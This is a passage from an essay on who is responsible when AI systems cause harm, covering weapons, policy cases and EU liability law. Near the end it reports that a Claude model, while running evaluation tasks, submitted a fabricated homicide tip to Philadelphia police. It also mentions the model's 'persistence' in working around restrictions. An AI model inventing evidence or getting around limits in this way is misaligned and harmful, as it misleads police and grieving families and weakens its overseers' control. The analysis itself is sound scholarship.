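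Others look for people who can answer for the weapon. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves the problem by spreading responsibility among its members. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone accept responsibility in advance, in return for the prestige of a high office, even if nothing else connects her to what the machine does. Her promise would ensure that someone had to explain what happened and bear the consequences, but it couldn't make her guilty of something she didn't cause and couldn't foresee.

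### Many people with partial control

Blame is also harder to assign when an AI agent is built on a language model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that developers, deployers and users each lack complete control over what such an agent does. A single act may depend on the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier text and the behaviour of other agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility could become too diffuse to have much effect.

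Someone with only partial control over what a program does can be to blame for the result. Suppose a developer knows that its model tends to rush payments, a bank removes the step where a clerk approves them, and the model sends a customer's savings to a fraudster. The developer and the bank can each be fully to blame for their own carelessness, because one party's blame doesn't shrink when another is also at fault. But the customer lost a fixed sum, so we need a rule for dividing it between them.

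People also need records to explain what went wrong. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a system that records what AI agents do and who gave them which authority and duties, so that investigators can trace the causes of harm. Such records could show that the harm happened because the approval step was missing, but somebody would still have to judge whether removing it was careless. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expresses more doubt about tracing causes, because there may be no continuous link between an agent's decision and any particular person. It suggests that evidence of negligent operating policies could still change how blame is divided. Three cases test how far we can judge people by the policies they chose.

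### A good policy that harms someone

A thousand clinics use the same security program, and its designer must decide whether it will pay ransoms. If it pays, criminals will attack every clinic once a year and collect $100,000 each time, or $100 million in total. If it refuses, there will be only one attack a year, by someone who wrongly expects it to pay and then destroys a clinic's records, costing the clinic's patients $5 million. The designer makes the program refuse. Some months later, it refuses to pay a $100,000 ransom that would have saved a clinic's records.

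The refusal, like taking Left in Bomb, comes from a good policy in the rare case where that policy turns out badly. On the policy view, the program was right to refuse. On the two-question view, the designer was right, but the program should have paid. On the designers-only view, the designer acted rightly if it was fair to expose patients to this risk, and the program's refusal was neither morally right nor wrong.

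If the risk was fair, nobody is to blame on any of these views, even though the program acted mistakenly on the two-question view. The patients still deserve an explanation, and the designer can give a good one by comparing the two policies. The patients also have a strong claim to compensation, because they were harmed by a policy that saved the clinics $100 million. A fund could compensate them in full if each clinic paid in $5,000 a year. The case for the fund is equally good whether or not the program should have paid the ransom.

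### A reckless policy that harms nobody

Another designer makes a self-driving car ignore its pedestrian detector at night because false alarms annoy the passengers. On each night trip, the car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone. It makes 1,000 night trips before her company notices and recalls it. The chance of at least one collision over those trips was about 9.5%, but nobody stepped into the road.

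In this case the designer did wrong, even though the car may never have acted wrongly. On every trip its cameras showed a clear road and it drove on, as a car with the best policy would have done. Each act can therefore be right on both the policy view and the two-question view, so looking for a wrong act by the car would not identify the designer as responsible.

Suppose a third designer makes the same choice with the same knowledge, and his car kills a pedestrian. Many people would blame him more, although the two designers differ only in luck. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this problem "moral luck" in 1976. If blame depends on control, as Matthias assumes, the two designers are equally to blame, but only the man owes compensation, because the woman caused no loss. He also owes the victim's family an explanation, and she owes one to the people she endangered,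 much as pilots have to account for near misses.

### Two cooperative programs that both defect

Companies A and B each submit an exact-match program to the negotiating game. Their engineers worked separately, so the texts differ, and both programs defect. Each company gains $1 million instead of $2 million, although both wanted to cooperate.

Either company could have secured cooperation by submitting the other's text, so each company's choice made a difference. But neither choice would have caused the loss on its own, and neither company knew what the other would submit. The programs they chose were not unusually bad either, since FairBot would also have gained only $1 million against an exact-match program.

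Supporters of the policy view can say that both programs were right to defect if exact match was the best policy the designers could have chosen with what they knew. On the two-question view, a causal decision theorist will say that defecting was rational whether or not exact match was the best policy. On the designers-only view, neither designer wronged the other, because both offered to cooperate on the same terms. The companies may still have been careless, because their engineers could have agreed on a text beforehand, or both used programs that recognise each other despite different wording, though neither company could have done either alone.

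*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) analyses such gaps. Even when nobody could have prevented an outcome, someone may be responsible for that fact. The paper proves that when at most *d* agents make a decision, *d* levels of this kind of responsibility are enough to close every gap. Suppose the two companies choose in turn. If A had published its text first, B could have prevented the loss by copying it, and would have been responsible for the loss if it hadn't. By keeping its text secret, A ensured that B couldn't prevent the loss, and B did the same to A.

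Whether the companies are to blame for this depends on why they kept their programs secret. Neither has a clear claim to compensation from the other, since they contributed equally and lost the same amount. If outsiders, such as workers at a supplier, had lost money because the deal failed, both companies would owe them an explanation, and it would be fair for the companies to split the cost of compensating them.

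### Programmers and deployers

A deployer may use a system in a way its programmer ruled out. Francis and Karhu adapt an example from Sparrow in which programmers make a weapon that selects targets liberally, on the explicit understanding that the military will use it only where there are no civilians. The military sends it to a place full of civilians, and it kills some of them. Francis and Karhu presume that the military is at fault.

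This seems right if the programmers had good reason to trust the military. If they knew it routinely ignored such restrictions, they would share the blame for supplying the weapon. A warning helps excuse the person who gives it only if she can reasonably expect people to follow it.

Warnings transfer control less effectively when the product is a language model. Matthias's operator becomes responsible because the manual specifies what the machine will do. No developer can write such a manual for a language model, since training may produce a policy that nobody intended. The developer still knows more about the model's general tendencies, while the deployer knows more about where it will work, what it can access and who is monitoring it. Each should answer mainly for what it was better placed to know. If a pharmacy uses a general chatbot to set drug doses against the developer's advice, the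 pharmacy is to blame for the errors. But if the developer can see that hundreds of pharmacies are doing this and keeps selling to them, having advised against it is a poor excuse.

### Holding the machine to account

Sparrow dismisses the idea of punishing machines, but The Gradient's article defends it for some future military robots. It argues that whether someone deserves blame depends on what blame is for, which is to mark an act as wrong and prompt the wrongdoer to admit this and change. A robot could admit a wrong and change without feeling pain if it had "machine guilt", an internal state that represents the wrong and its seriousness and causes the robot to revise its behaviour.

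People might well accept holding robots responsible. In one experiment the article describes, a robot called Robovie wrongly told participants that they had lost a game. Researchers were secretly controlling it, but most participants thought it was acting on its own. Afterwards, 65% held it accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. This shows that people are willing to blame robots, but it doesn't show that robots deserve blame.

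Even if a robot can deserve blame, blaming it may achieve little that retraining wouldn't. The article accepts that designers could make robots that correct themselves as soon as someone points out a mistake, without punishment. Blaming the robot also doesn't excuse anyone else, just as an employee's guilt doesn't excuse an employer who ignored the risk. A robot that owns nothing can't compensate the people it harms.

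A better argument for holding machines to account is that some may outlast their owners. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical case in which people trust an AI to settle a certain kind of dispute and keep relying on it after its owner is gone. Victims of its mistakes would have no owner to sue. Lawmakers could require such a system to have insurance or its own fund, which would compensate victims without anyone having to decide whether a machine can be guilty.

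### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had instructed it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the company had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It left the name and contact fields empty. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer.

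Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while a note in the company's report gives 8 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records. It had gone to spam, so it had never reached homicide investigators.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact" and says that Claude appeared to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that it was serious for an AI to present fabricated information as if it came from someone who knew about a homicide. These statements are compatible because Anthropic was mainly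 describing the model's apparent purpose and the harm done, while the police were objecting to the risk and the delay.

Blame is easier to assign here than in many cases involving AI agents, because Anthropic both developed the model and ran the test. A model that performs invented tasks on random pages is likely to come across a form that somebody relies on, and Anthropic could have told it not to submit forms. So although nobody could have predicted this particular tip, that is a weak excuse for the policy behind the test. The model apparently didn't intend to deceive anyone, but that doesn't excuse the company either, since people can be careless without meaning to mislead.

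If the goals include not misleading the police, the act was wrong on both the policy view and the two-question view. No good policy includes sending them invented evidence, and sending it did no good on this occasion. On the designers-only view, only Anthropic's conduct can be morally wrong, so the company is answerable for what happened on all three views. In Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", by which it means working around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't fit the tip well, because the instructions had left the model free to submit the form.

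The tip did little harm, largely by luck. The police haven't explained why it went to spam, and there is no sign that Anthropic caused this. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have wasted hours on it or raised the family's hopes. Anthropic is as much to blame as it would have been then, though it has little to compensate anyone for.

Anthropic owed the police a prompt explanation, since they had no way of knowing that an AI had written the tip. It has since published its account and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification. When a company investigates its own model, outsiders can't easily check its explanation.

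### What the law requires

Courts generally treat AI systems as objects. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes cases about self-driving cars in which the driver, the company behind the driving system or others in the supply chain, such as the dealer, can be responsible depending on what they did, but the car never is.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable to compensate people for damage from defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. A European Parliament summary says that it extends the definition of a product to software. heise online's *EU directive* explains that it covers injury, property damage and loss of data, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that suppliers of faulty components are also liable. The injured person still has to prove the case, although the European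 Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* notes that the new rules make this easier.

The directive applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) corrected the date in May from 9 December. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. Developers who keep retraining a system may therefore be unable to rely on its original release date to stay under the previous rules.

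Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effects of any ability to keep learning after release. The maker of Matthias's elevator couldn't escape liability merely by pointing out that the elevator had changed its own settings. But the executive who missed his meeting would get nothing under the directive, because his loss was purely financial.

The directive would also leave gaps in the three cases. A patient whose treatment suffered when the clinic lost its records would have to show that the security program was defective, which is difficult if the program followed the best available policy. The reckless car caused no damage, so nobody could claim compensation. Companies A and B couldn't either, because the directive compensates only natural persons.

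The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties before anyone gets hurt, so it can apply to a reckless designer whose system has not yet caused harm. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and market it under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their work. Under its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, providers must manage the risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and retain the logs they control. A deployer can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose. For example, a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants takes on the provider's duties.
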